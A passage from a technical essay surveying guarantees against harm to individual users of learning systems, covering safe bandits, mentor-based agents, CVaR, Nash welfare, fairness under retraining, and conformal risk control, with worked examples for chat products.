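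This is a weaker guarantee than Plaut and colleagues' subconstant regret, and it suits individual users poorly. The algorithm is designed to risk mistakes that are "bad but not catastrophic", and the limit on how bad they can be rises with the number of rounds, T. With 100 million rounds and L = 1, it may allow a loss in a single round of about 18 times the greatest benefit any answer can bring. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed T, and that it no longer counts as catastrophic when T is large enough. But although more users make for more rounds, they don't reduce the harm to the person who suffers the loss.

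When a person's inputs are very unfamiliar, the agent abstains. It learns nothing by abstaining, so it never finds out whether it could have helped that person.

### Agents with beliefs about the world

Another approach uses Bayesian beliefs instead of the measure of distance. The agent starts with a set of possible models of the world, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes more.

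*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that considers just enough of its most probable models for their combined probability to reach β. The agent chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those models. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

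With high probability, such an agent never causes an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not describe the event in advance. The proof pairs the true model of the world with a twin that is identical until the event occurs, after which the twin predicts zero reward forever. No observation can tell the two apart before the event, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering the twin and avoids the event. If w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's initial probability relative to it, the chance that the agent causes the event on its own is at most

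(1 − β) / (cw)

If c and w are both 1 in 1,000, keeping this chance below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. The true model must also be among those the agent considers. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking tends to zero, but the theorem gives no rate for either. The calculation is also intractable for rich sets of models. The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of a harm. Once a harm has happened to one user, it is no longer unprecedented, so protecting other users would require treating the same harm to each person as a separate event.

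Kosoy obtains definite rates by assuming a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some minimum probability. The agent follows the best plan under a hypothesis drawn from its beliefs, but if the next action is one the advisor would never take under some remaining hypothesis, it lets the advisor act instead. Since the advisor need only take the best action occasionally, the agent can do much better than the advisor.

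The bound on the number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the effective time horizon. For a horizon of 100 million rounds, that root is 100. But the bound also grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so a large set of hypotheses makes it much higher, while a small set is less likely to include the true one.

### Staying close to a known baseline

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers developers who already have a system with a well-understood record. In its example, a company wants to try new versions of its website without ever falling more than 10% behind the revenue the current version would have earned. The paper treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learning agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. At every time t, the agent's total reward must be at least (1 − α) times what the default, here the current website, would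 have earned. In this example, α is 0.1.

Their algorithm tracks a budget equal to the surplus over this minimum. It tries the most promising option if, by a cautious estimate, the budget will stay positive, and otherwise uses the default to build up the surplus. With K alternatives and a default reward of μ₀, this caution adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of this order in the worst case.

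The guarantee holds at all times but is still an aggregate, because earlier users' good results can offset a later user's bad one. If the default yields a reward of 0.5 per interaction, each use adds 0.05 to the budget and each worthless response uses 0.45. Nine uses of the default therefore allow one worthless response, and a million allow about 111,000. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) adapts the method to decisions that depend on each user's circumstances, but also limits only the total loss. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) instead requires the expected reward of every action to stay above the chosen fraction of the baseline, so a surplus from one user cannot offset a loss to another.

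Safe bandits also apply a limit in every round. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give each action a reward and a cost, such as the chance that a notification drives a customer away. With high probability, the expected cost of every chosen action must stay below a threshold τ. Knowing one safe action beforehand is "absolutely necessary", since the limit applies from the first round.

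The price is slower learning. If the safe action has reward r₀ and cost c₀, the regret bound is proportional to

((1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)) · √T

A safe action that barely meets the limit leaves little room for experiments. With a limit of 1%, this factor is five times as large for a safe action at 0.9% as for one at 0.5% with the same reward.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) shows how an agent can explore within such limits. The agent combines an action known to be safe with a small amount of an untested one, and expands the set of actions it knows to be safe as it learns. Its regret over T rounds is of order √T log T. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) also requires safety in all rounds with high probability. Its agent explores first and then exploits what it has learned. Pacchiano and colleagues report that its regret is of order T^(2/3).

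These methods come closest to a per-interaction guarantee, but they limit the expected harm given what the agent can observe. If two users look identical to the agent and one is far more vulnerable, the limit applies to the average harm across both. The methods also assume that harm changes predictably, usually linearly, as an action changes. This is reasonable for a drug dose, which a doctor can raise slightly, but there is no obvious way to mix a safe reply with 5% of an untested one.

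### Applying the theorems to chat products

A chat product could not easily supply the mentor these theorems need. If 1% of 100 million conversations each required a five-minute answer from a human, the work would take about 83,000 hours, which a large company could afford. The 2025 bound gives 43% for ten dimensions, which would raise the total to about 3.6 million hours. Language models typically represent text with thousands of dimensions, so under these bounds the mentor would have to answer nearly every message. The mentor would also have to reply while the user waited and read conversations that many people would want to keep private.

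The developer would also have to change what the system learns from. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the mentor's actions, whereas Composer and the chatbot trained on hearts learned from users' reactions. A developer can use both, but the theorem does not cover updates based on users' reactions.

With a mentor, the users least like past users receive the most human help. This could benefit someone with a rare illness or an unusual dialect, but only if the mentor understands them well enough to help them better than the model would. Without a mentor, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm refuses these users indefinitely, so the harm rate could be low mainly because they receive no service.

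A user who only appears familiar may be in more danger. Plaut and colleagues illustrate local generalization with spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable distance measure must treat them as different. In a chat, a person with a headache and a person considering suicide can send the same question about how many tablets they can take. The distance between their messages is zero, but they need different replies. Unless earlier messages or other information distinguish these users, the system cannot observe everything relevant about its situation, and the theorem's assumption fails.

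Refusal is usually a safe default when someone asks for help making a weapon, but it could be fatal when someone asks whether their chest pain is an emergency. If every possible reply carries a risk above the limit, Pacchiano and colleagues' method has no safe action to start from. The previous version of the model is a more realistic baseline, since the developer has records of how it behaved. A per-round limit relative to that version would protect users from a worse update, but not from the kinds of harm the previous version already caused.

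The theorems fit best where a few measurable features determine the right action and qualified staff are already available, as with dosing a drug under a doctor's supervision. A chat service might use the same approach for a narrow set of conversations, such as those about self-harm, by passing uncertain cases to trained people. A test for unfamiliar inputs would not be enough to pick out those conversations, because a suicidal message may closely resemble thousands the system has seen before. The test would also flag unfamiliar but harmless requests, such as one for a poem in an invented language.

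## Measures that lie between the average and the worst case

The theorems on irreparable mistakes require a mentor or a safe default, and a chat service seldom has either for every user. A developer who cannot promise that nobody will suffer serious harm may still want to promise more than low average harm. Some measures average harm over only the worst-off fraction of cases. Others average everyone's welfare but give extra weight to low welfare. Both kinds have an adjustable setting that ranges from the plain average to the single worst case, and that setting determines whether policy A or policy B ranks higher.

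### Value at risk and CVaR

Banks use value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR) to describe how bad their losses could be. Let X be the harm in a randomly chosen case, such as one user's risk over the year, and let τ be the fraction of cases that count as the tail. Value at risk is the lowest level of harm that at most a fraction τ of cases exceed. CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the average harm within the worst fraction τ:

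CVaR_τ(X) = min_v { v + (1/τ) · E[max(X − v, 0)] }

The minimum occurs when v is the value at risk. The expectation then includes only harm above v. Dividing it by τ gives the average excess over v among the worst cases, and adding v gives the average harm in those cases. CVaR equals the ordinary average when τ is 1 and approaches the worst case as τ tends to zero (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*).

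Policy A gives everyone a risk of 0.0001, so its value at risk and its CVaR are both 0.0001 for any τ. Under policy B, the worst-placed 1% of a million users are 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a 5% risk and 9,000 have none. Their average risk is 0.005, so B's CVaR at 1% is 50 times A's. But B's value at risk at 1% is zero, because only 0.1% of users face any risk. A developer who relied on value at risk would choose B and overlook the 1,000 exposed users.

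Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, criticise value at risk for ignoring how serious the losses beyond the threshold are. They also argue that any sensible measure of risk must be coherent, which means meeting four conditions:

- More harm in every case never lowers the measure.
- Doubling every harm doubles it.
- Adding a fixed amount of harm to every case adds that amount to it.
- The measure for a combination never exceeds the sum of the measures for its parts (subadditivity).

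Value at risk is not subadditive. Suppose an update contains two changes, each of which does one unit of harm to a different 0.6% of users. Value at risk at 1% is zero for each change but one for the whole update, because the update harms 1.2% of users. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* points out that this flaw could give a large firm an incentive to split in two. A developer could similarly get a harmful update through a value-at-risk test by releasing the two changes separately.

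CVaR is 0.6 for each change and 1 for the update, which is less than the sum of the changes' CVaRs. Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that CVaR is always subadditive. Over the worst cases for the combined harm, the average combined harm is the average of the first harm plus the average of the second. Neither average can exceed that harm's average over its own worst cases.

CVaR also equals the highest average harm in any subgroup that contains at least a fraction τ of the population, since the subgroup with the highest average is the worst-off fraction τ. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing this as a notion of fairness. A limit on CVaR at τ = 1% therefore also limits the average harm in every group that makes up at least 1% of users, including groups nobody has thought to define. Smaller groups get less protection, and the average harm in a group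 of 0.1% of users could be up to ten times the limit.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) notes that if harm is never negative, CVaR lies between the average and the average divided by τ. An aggregate guarantee therefore limits CVaR, but only weakly. For example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on average harm still allows a CVaR of 1% among the worst-off 1% of users.

The main objection to CVaR is that τ is a moral choice. B's CVaR is 0.00005/τ for any τ above 0.1%, so A has the lower CVaR whenever τ is below one half. But the earlier alternative that exposed 1,000 people to a 1% risk and everyone else to none has ten expected victims instead of A's hundred, and its CVaR is 0.00001/τ. A developer who looks at the worst-off 1% would choose A over this alternative, while one who looks at the worst-off 20% would choose the alternative. Data cannot settle which fraction is right, because the answer depends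 on how many extra victims are acceptable to spread the risk.

### Risks, outcomes and interactions

The verdict also depends on what the developer puts in the tail. Löhr and colleagues distinguish three ways to combine differences between people with each person's luck. The table shows the results of all three for the two policies at τ = 1%, counting serious harm as 1 and no harm as 0.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
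|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of people's risks | 0.0001 | 0.005 | A |
| CVaR of people's actual outcomes (expected) | 0.01 | 0.005 | B |
| Average of each person's own CVaR | 0.01 | 0.001 | B |

The CVaR of people's risks is an ex ante measure, and it is the only version that shows that B concentrates the danger on a few people. The CVaR of actual outcomes is an ex post measure. When fewer than 1% of people suffer a yes-or-no harm, all the victims fall within the tail, so this CVaR is the average multiplied by 100. It is more informative when harms vary in severity. Averaging each person's own CVaR can let small errors for most patients offset large errors for a few, as Löhr and colleagues note. They use the CVaR of all outcomes instead, because they want large errors to be rare across the whole population, whatever their origin.

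Averaging harm over the worst interactions can also hide harm that is visible when averaging over the worst-off users. Suppose 10,000 of a million users have ten exchanges a year, all bad, while the others have 1,000 each, all good. The average harm per exchange among the worst-off 1% of users is 1, the maximum. But their exchanges make up only about 0.01% of the total, so CVaR over the worst 1% of exchanges is about 0.01. A company that samples conversations rather than people would therefore largely miss its occasional users.

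### Power means and Nash welfare

Power means keep everyone in the calculation. If wᵢ is user i's welfare, which must be positive, then

M_p = ((1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the p-mean is the ordinary average. As p tends to zero, it becomes the geometric mean, the Nth root of everyone's welfare multiplied together, which economists call Nash welfare. As p tends to minus infinity, it becomes the lowest welfare of any person. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) describes this last case as fully Rawlsian. When p is below 1, moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the p-mean, as long as the transfer does not reverse their positions.

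Taking each user's welfare to be one minus their risk gives these results:

| Power mean | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, p = 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |
| Nash welfare, p = 0 | 0.9999 | 0.999949 |
| p = −10 | 0.9999 | 0.99993 |
| p = −30 | 0.9999 | 0.99988 |
| Minimum | 0.9999 | 0.95 |

Economists value Nash welfare as a compromise between fairness and efficiency, but it is higher under policy B. Nash welfare ranks policies by the average logarithm of welfare, and the logarithm of 1 − r is very close to −r when the risk r is small. A 5% risk therefore counts as about 513 times as bad as a 0.01% risk, while an impartial observer would switch to policy A only at 1,000 times. Among power means, A does better only when the exponent p is below about −24.

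This result depends on what level of risk counts as zero welfare. Multiplying everyone's welfare by a positive constant doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks policies, but moving the zero point can. If a user with a 6% risk counted as having zero welfare, A would have the higher Nash welfare. A developer who uses Nash welfare as a fairness measure therefore makes a moral choice in setting the zero point, and when harms are rare, that choice can matter more than the formula.

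### Nash regret

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure regret with Nash welfare instead of average reward. In their main example, T patients arrive one after another and each receives one of k drugs. Let μ* be the best drug's success rate and mₜ patient t's expected success rate before the trial begins. Then

Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T)^(1/T)

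Each round represents a different person, so Nash regret penalises a trial that sacrifices its early patients. Nash regret is at least as large as average regret because it uses a geometric mean, which never exceeds the ordinary mean.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method that always picks the option whose reward could plausibly be highest, can fail badly on this measure. In an example from Barman and colleagues, it chooses between one drug that always works and another that almost never does. It tries the bad drug at least log T times. Because the rounds in which it does so are almost entirely predictable from the start, the patients in those rounds have expected success rates so close to zero that the geometric mean falls to 1/T or less, and Nash regret is close to its maximum of 1.

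The paper's algorithm begins by assigning drugs at random, which gives every early patient an expected success rate of at least μ*/k. It then chooses the drug with the highest estimated success rate plus a margin for uncertainty. Its Nash regret is of order √(k log T / T), which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible because no algorithm can guarantee even average regret below order √(k/T).

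The random assignment makes patients' prospects fairer without necessarily making anyone healthier, like Diamond's coin toss for a single dose of medicine. Some early patients still receive the bad drug. Barman and colleagues considered using realised outcomes instead, but a single failed treatment would then reduce the geometric mean to zero, even if everyone had received the best drug. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (Sawarni, Pal and Barman, 2023) adds that an algorithm must try every option at least once, so one worthless option is enough to make it zero. Nash regret therefore supports only an ex ante guarantee.

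Even as an ex ante measure, Nash regret can be close to zero when one person in a large population is neglected. Suppose 999,999 patients are certain to be cured and one has a one-in-a-million chance of being cured. Average regret is about 0.000001 and Nash regret about 0.000014. The neglected patient counts for more under Nash regret, but both numbers are too small for a developer to notice.

Later work extends the guarantee to linear bandits, in which an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its d features and the system must learn the weights. For unlimited sets of options, Sawarni and colleagues proved an upper bound of order d^(5/4)/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the known lower bound is of order d/√T. Sarkar and colleagues closed this gap. Their algorithm explores until its estimate of the best reward is large compared with the uncertainty, then switches to a standard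 algorithm. For the simpler problem with k options, *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) finds that a nearly standard UCB algorithm is enough.

Sarkar and colleagues also bound regret for other power means. For negative p, the bound is larger by a factor of d^(|p|/2) · max{1, |p|}. With ten features (d = 10) and p = −24, roughly where A overtakes B, that factor is 24 trillion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the values of p where a power mean would reveal B's concentrated risk.

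Unlike a drug trial, a model update affects all users at once. Zhang, Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, study decisions that each affect the same N people, and measure Nash welfare in every round. If rewards come from a fixed distribution, the best possible total regret grows as T^((N−1)/N). With ten people and all constants set to one, average regret falls to 10% only after ten billion rounds. If an adversary chooses the rewards and the system observes only the results of its own choices, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret. Regret of order √T, ignoring logarithms, is possible if the system also learns how everyone would have fared under each alternative, but a developer can rarely observe that.

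### How training on the average can drive a minority away

A system that learns from deployment can change who its users are. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a developer who retrains a system in every round to minimise average loss over its current users. If group k has λₖ members with average loss Rₖ, its expected size in the next round is

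λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here bₖ is the number of newcomers and ν(Rₖ) is the share of members who stay, which falls as their loss rises.

In one example, half the users want the answer 1 and the other half want −1, but the system must give everyone the same number. Loss is the squared distance between that number and the user's preferred answer, and the share of users who stay falls exponentially with loss. An answer of 0 gives both groups equal loss, but it is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, retraining moves the answer towards that group's preference. Members of the other group then have higher loss and leave faster, which moves the answer further. The only other answers that retraining leaves unchanged are 1 and −1.

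Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy for two groups of equal size. In most runs, accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds for the group that became the minority.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can rise when minority users leave a system, because the shrinking group contributes less to it. Suppose 90% of users have a 5% error rate and the other 10% have a 20% error rate, for an average of 6.5%. If the minority shrinks to 2% of users and its error rate doubles to 40%, the average falls to 5.7%, even though nobody is better off. CVaR can have the same flaw if the developer calculates it only for people who still use the system.

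Recommender systems can develop the same feedback loop. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), users who received no recommendation left, and their replacements were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. One group ended up with 8.9% of users, although the platform had no initial bias against it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes such an outcome as a stable equilibrium, so the imbalance would not correct itself. But *Stay or Stray* (2026) proves that a recommender can retain both groups if their average characteristics differ enough for it to tell them apart and serve each one well. These results all depend on assumed rules for when people leave, so they show how a minority could disappear but not how often this happens.

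### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over every moderate reweighting of the training data. The developer need not know who belongs to which group, only the smallest group share a that the training should protect. The method minimises

C · √(E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]) + η, where C = √(2(1/a − 1)² + 1)

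Here ℓ is the loss on one example and η is a threshold. As with CVaR, losses below the threshold have no effect, but squaring the excess gives the largest losses more weight than CVaR does. The minimum over η is an upper bound on the average loss of every group whose share is at least *a*. In the simulation, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained models on five mixtures of the two dialects, and 1,000 crowdworkers used the models to retype tweets. The researchers then simulated how the user groups would change, based on the workers' satisfaction and whether they said they would keep using the system. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell only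 slightly for Standard American English. The workers typed tweets assigned to them and nobody actually left a service, so the results are better evidence about the quality of the suggestions than about long-term retention.

The method protects groups much better than individuals. To protect a single user in a million, C would have to be about 1.4 million, and the bound would usually be too loose to be useful. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an adversary can create examples with high losses that resemble a minority. This is a serious concern for chatbots, because users who want help with something dangerous also have high losses under a well-behaved model, and giving their feedback more weight would train the model to provide that help.

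Language model developers face a related problem when they combine many people's preferences into one reward. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a group's influence then depends on how often its preferences appear in the data. Its method optimises separate rewards for different kinds of preference, which narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) evaluates each response against the reward structure of its own preference group, so the majority's ratings do not set the standard for everyone.

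Other methods aim directly at the worst-off group. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of training from human feedback, describes one that solves

min_θ max_w Σ_g w_g · L_g(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L_g(θ) is the loss on group g's preferences, and the group weights w_g sum to one. During training, weight shifts towards whichever group has the highest loss. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The developer must know which group each preference came from.

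A worst-group objective can still fail the smallest groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the group with the lowest reward, and found that the minority's scores got worse as its share of the data shrank. This is probably because a few examples are not enough to estimate what a small group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* addresses this by learning features common to all groups' preferences, so the majority's data can improve the estimates for the minority.

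Tail training can also distort a model's predictions. Löhr and colleagues consider two outcomes with true probabilities of 80% and 20%. Under a standard scoring rule, a model minimises its average loss by reporting those probabilities. If only losses above a threshold of 0.5 count, it does best by reporting about 61% and 39%. This limits the loss when the unlikely outcome occurs, but a patient who asks about the chance of recovery would get a misleading answer.

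### Certifying a limit on the tail

Training to reduce tail losses does not guarantee a low CVaR, so a developer needs separate evidence of how the finished system performs. *Quantile Risk Control* uses a sample of losses to calculate high-probability upper bounds on quantile-based measures, including CVaR. In one experiment on ranking nursery-school applicants, it bounded CVaR separately for families in two financial situations. Zollo and colleagues' prompt risk control uses similar bounds to choose a prompt for a language model. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the mean, value at risk and CVaR as different weighted averages of quantiles, so one method can cover all three.

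These guarantees assume that future cases will resemble the sample. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which controls CVaR directly, requires exchangeable losses, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. A system that learns from deployment breaks this assumption, because each update can change the losses.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by adjusting a safety filter after every interaction. In the main experiment, the filter blocks any response whose machine-assigned toxicity score exceeds a threshold. After each round, the algorithm lowers the threshold if a running estimate of tail harm is above the target and raises it if the estimate is below. It also updates an estimate of where the tail begins. After T rounds, the CVaR of all the losses exceeds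 the target by at most an amount of order 1/√T, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

The researchers tested the algorithm on responses from a small Llama model, aiming for an average toxicity of 0.1 among the worst 15% of rounds. The algorithm kept this average close to the target even when they made toxic responses more common over time. A fixed threshold, chosen from the first 1,000 samples, kept toxicity well below the target but blocked far more responses than necessary. The researchers used a second toxicity classifier in place of human raters, so the experiment tested whether the algorithm could control a score rather than harm to people.

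Certifying a smaller tail takes far more data, because it contains the events a developer observes least often. Löhr and colleagues address the resulting uncertainty by guarding against every probability distribution that is plausible given the evidence. Under Chen and colleagues' bounds, if losses range from 0 to 1, guaranteeing a CVaR within 0.01 of the target takes about 2.3 million interactions for the worst 15%, but about 66 billion for the worst 1%. Even at the 400 million requests a day that Cursor reported for Tab, collecting 66 billion interactions would take more than five months. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments came close to the target much sooner.

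The guarantee also applies to interactions rather than users. If everyone uses the system equally often, the worst 1% of interactions could be all the interactions of 1% of users. Most people have too few interactions for a per-user version of the guarantee, as with the bounds on groupwise regret.

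## What data can certify about one person

Tail measures protect large groups much better than individuals, because one person supplies so little data. A developer could add records from similar people, but the next person may still be an exception, however many records there are. Even a person's own records never show what would have happened to them without the system. Developers offer each person one strong guarantee, differential privacy, but it covers a different kind of harm.

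### Coverage on average and coverage for each person

Conformal prediction is a method for turning any model's predictions into ranges with a guaranteed error rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a new patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With a target of 95%, the simplest version works as follows:

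1. The doctor sets aside some past patients, say 99, and trains a model on the rest.
2. The model predicts the outcomes of the 99, and the doctor records how far off each prediction was.
3. The doctor takes the 95th smallest of these errors, q.
4. The new patient gets a range that extends q above and below the model's prediction.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, their error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than q. This is true however bad the model is, though a bad model gives wide ranges.

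Write X for a person's recorded features, Y for their outcome, and C(X) for the range. The method provides a marginal guarantee:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The probability here is an average over everyone who might walk in. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the total, the 95% average survives as long as the ranges are right for about 99% of everyone else. A conditional guarantee rules this out by requiring the same accuracy at every value x of the features:

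P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

The marginal guarantee is an aggregate guarantee. The conditional guarantee is close to a per-user guarantee, but it still averages over people with identical recorded features.

### Why the next person can always be the exception

Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide the conditional guarantee for every possible population. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that does so must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every person whose exact features have zero probability of recurring. An unlimited range for the change in a patient's blood pressure, for example, would always be correct but would give the patient no information.

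Suppose a patient is 43.7 years old, weighs 81.2 kg and has a blood test result unlike any in the records, and that patients with slightly different numbers all did well. The data are still consistent with a population in which outcomes change abruptly at this patient's exact combination, because nobody with that combination has been observed. A guarantee for every population has to cover that one too. The proof does not apply to features that many people share exactly, such as a yes-or-no answer, because the data can then contain many identical cases. But each user has fewer exact matches as a developer records more about its users.

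The same difficulty affects estimates of a user's risk, which is the average of a yes-or-no outcome given that user's features. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that similar limits apply to such averages.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, one that covers every group making up at least a fraction δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. Then even if all the errors fall on one such group, its error rate is at most α. To keep errors to at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, the doctor needs ranges that are right 99.5% of the time, which may be very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better while covering all such groups in all populations.

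For a group that makes up one millionth of the population, the overall error rate has to be 1 in 20 million, so the procedure above needs about 20 million held-out cases to give a finite range.

### Listed groups and long-run averages

Guarantees become practical again when the developer lists the groups in advance. If the groups do not overlap, the doctor can run the procedure separately in each, for example for men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. If they do overlap, Barber and colleagues give each person the widest range that any of their groups requires. These ranges are close to the best of this form if the collection of groups has a low enough VC dimension, a measure of complexity, for the amount of data. If the collection is too complex, the crude method is again the best available.

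A list of groups cannot usefully include every user as a group of one, because a 95% range requires at least 19 earlier cases with known outcomes from the same group, and a 99.99% range requires 9,999. Someone who types all day might generate 9,999 outcomes for a keyboard's word suggestions, but nobody can do so for a harm that happens to a person only once.

Adaptive conformal inference does without exchangeability, which any update to the system can break, by adjusting the permitted error level αₜ after every case. Let eₜ be 1 if the range missed the true outcome and 0 if it did not. The rule is

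αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next range, and a hit narrows it slightly. If αₜ falls below zero, the range covers everything, so the next case cannot be a miss. If αₜ rises above one, the range is empty and the next case must be a miss. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the rule over T cases shows that the average error rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/(γT), ignoring the sign. With α and α₁ at 5%, γ at 0.01 and 100,000 cases, the difference is at most about 0.1 percentage points.

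This holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chooses, provided the system learns the true outcome after each case. But it is an average over time, so the misses could all fall on the same few people.

### Harm depends on an outcome nobody sees

A comparative guarantee has a further problem because harm in Kallus's sense depends on two outcomes for the same person. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) imagine an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average effect is positive, so a developer who looks only at averages would give the intervention to everyone.

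Suppose each outcome is either good or bad. In a randomised trial, 60% of the people who get the intervention do well, compared with 40% of those who do not. A very different population would produce the same results:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 60% | 20% |
| Harmed | 40% | 0% |
| Good outcome either way | 0% | 40% |
| Bad outcome either way | 0% | 40% |
| Good outcomes with the intervention | 60% | 60% |
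| Good outcomes without it | 40% | 40% |

A larger trial would measure the last two rows more precisely, but the harm rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Unlike the shortage of similar people, this obstacle would remain even with unlimited data on the whole population. An absolute limit avoids it, because a developer can check how often users come to serious harm without knowing what would otherwise have happened to them.

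Recorded features can narrow the range. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the shares of people with features x who do well with and without the intervention. Anyone harmed by it does badly with it and well without it, so the harm rate among these people is at most

min{1 − μ₁(x), μ₀(x)}

Kallus proved that this is the lowest upper limit the data can support. For the whole group above, the limit is 40%. If 90% of the younger members do well with the intervention and 10% do well without it, the limit for them is 10%.

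### Deciding whom to treat

Jin and Egami use this limit in a method called conformal policy learning, which decides who should get an intervention. If π(X) is the decision for a new person, with 1 for the intervention and 0 for none, the method guarantees that

P(Y(π(X)) < Y(0)) ≤ α

The chance that the rule makes a new person worse off than no intervention would have is therefore at most α.

The method requires knowing which past participants the intervention harmed or would have harmed, which nobody can observe. Jin and Egami instead use a proxy label that flags everyone who received the intervention and did badly, and everyone who did not receive it and did well. The label flags anyone the intervention would harm, whether or not they received it, but it also flags many other people, so it overstates the harm.

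The method then calculates a p-value, which is small when the new person resembles few of the flagged cases:

p = (1 + K) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of past participants in the comparison, and K is the number of flagged participants who looked at least as promising as the new person. In the version that aims for the best average outcome, people look promising if their predicted benefit is large relative to the upper limit on their harm rate. The new person gets the intervention if p is at most α and the predicted benefit is positive. With 999 past participants and an α of 2.5%, a person with a positive predicted benefit qualifies if K is 14 (p = 1.5%) but not if K is 30 (p = 3.1%).

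The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as in the blood pressure example. If the true labels were available, the chance that a new person both had a p-value of at most α and would be harmed by the intervention could not exceed α. Using proxies can only increase K, which makes the rule more cautious. To limit the excess caution, Jin and Egami compare each kind of person with whichever half of the experiment should produce fewer false flags.

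The guarantee holds even if the prediction models are wrong, but the new person must come from the same population as the participants, and the intervention must stay the same. An updated chatbot is a new intervention, so a developer who releases a version every five hours would need a new experiment for each version, or some reason to think the old results still apply.

### A test on conspiracy beliefs

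Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. A control group had a neutral conversation with ChatGPT. The original study found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average and the effect lasted at least two months.

Jin and Egami counted an outcome as good if the person's belief score was below 50 after the conversation. They built the rule on 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 667, with a harm limit of 2.5%.

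| Rule | People given the intervention | Estimated upper limit on harm rate | Estimated share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, for the most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

Using the features lowered the estimated upper limit on the harm rate of treating everyone from about 10%, the share of the control group with a good outcome, to 3.9%.

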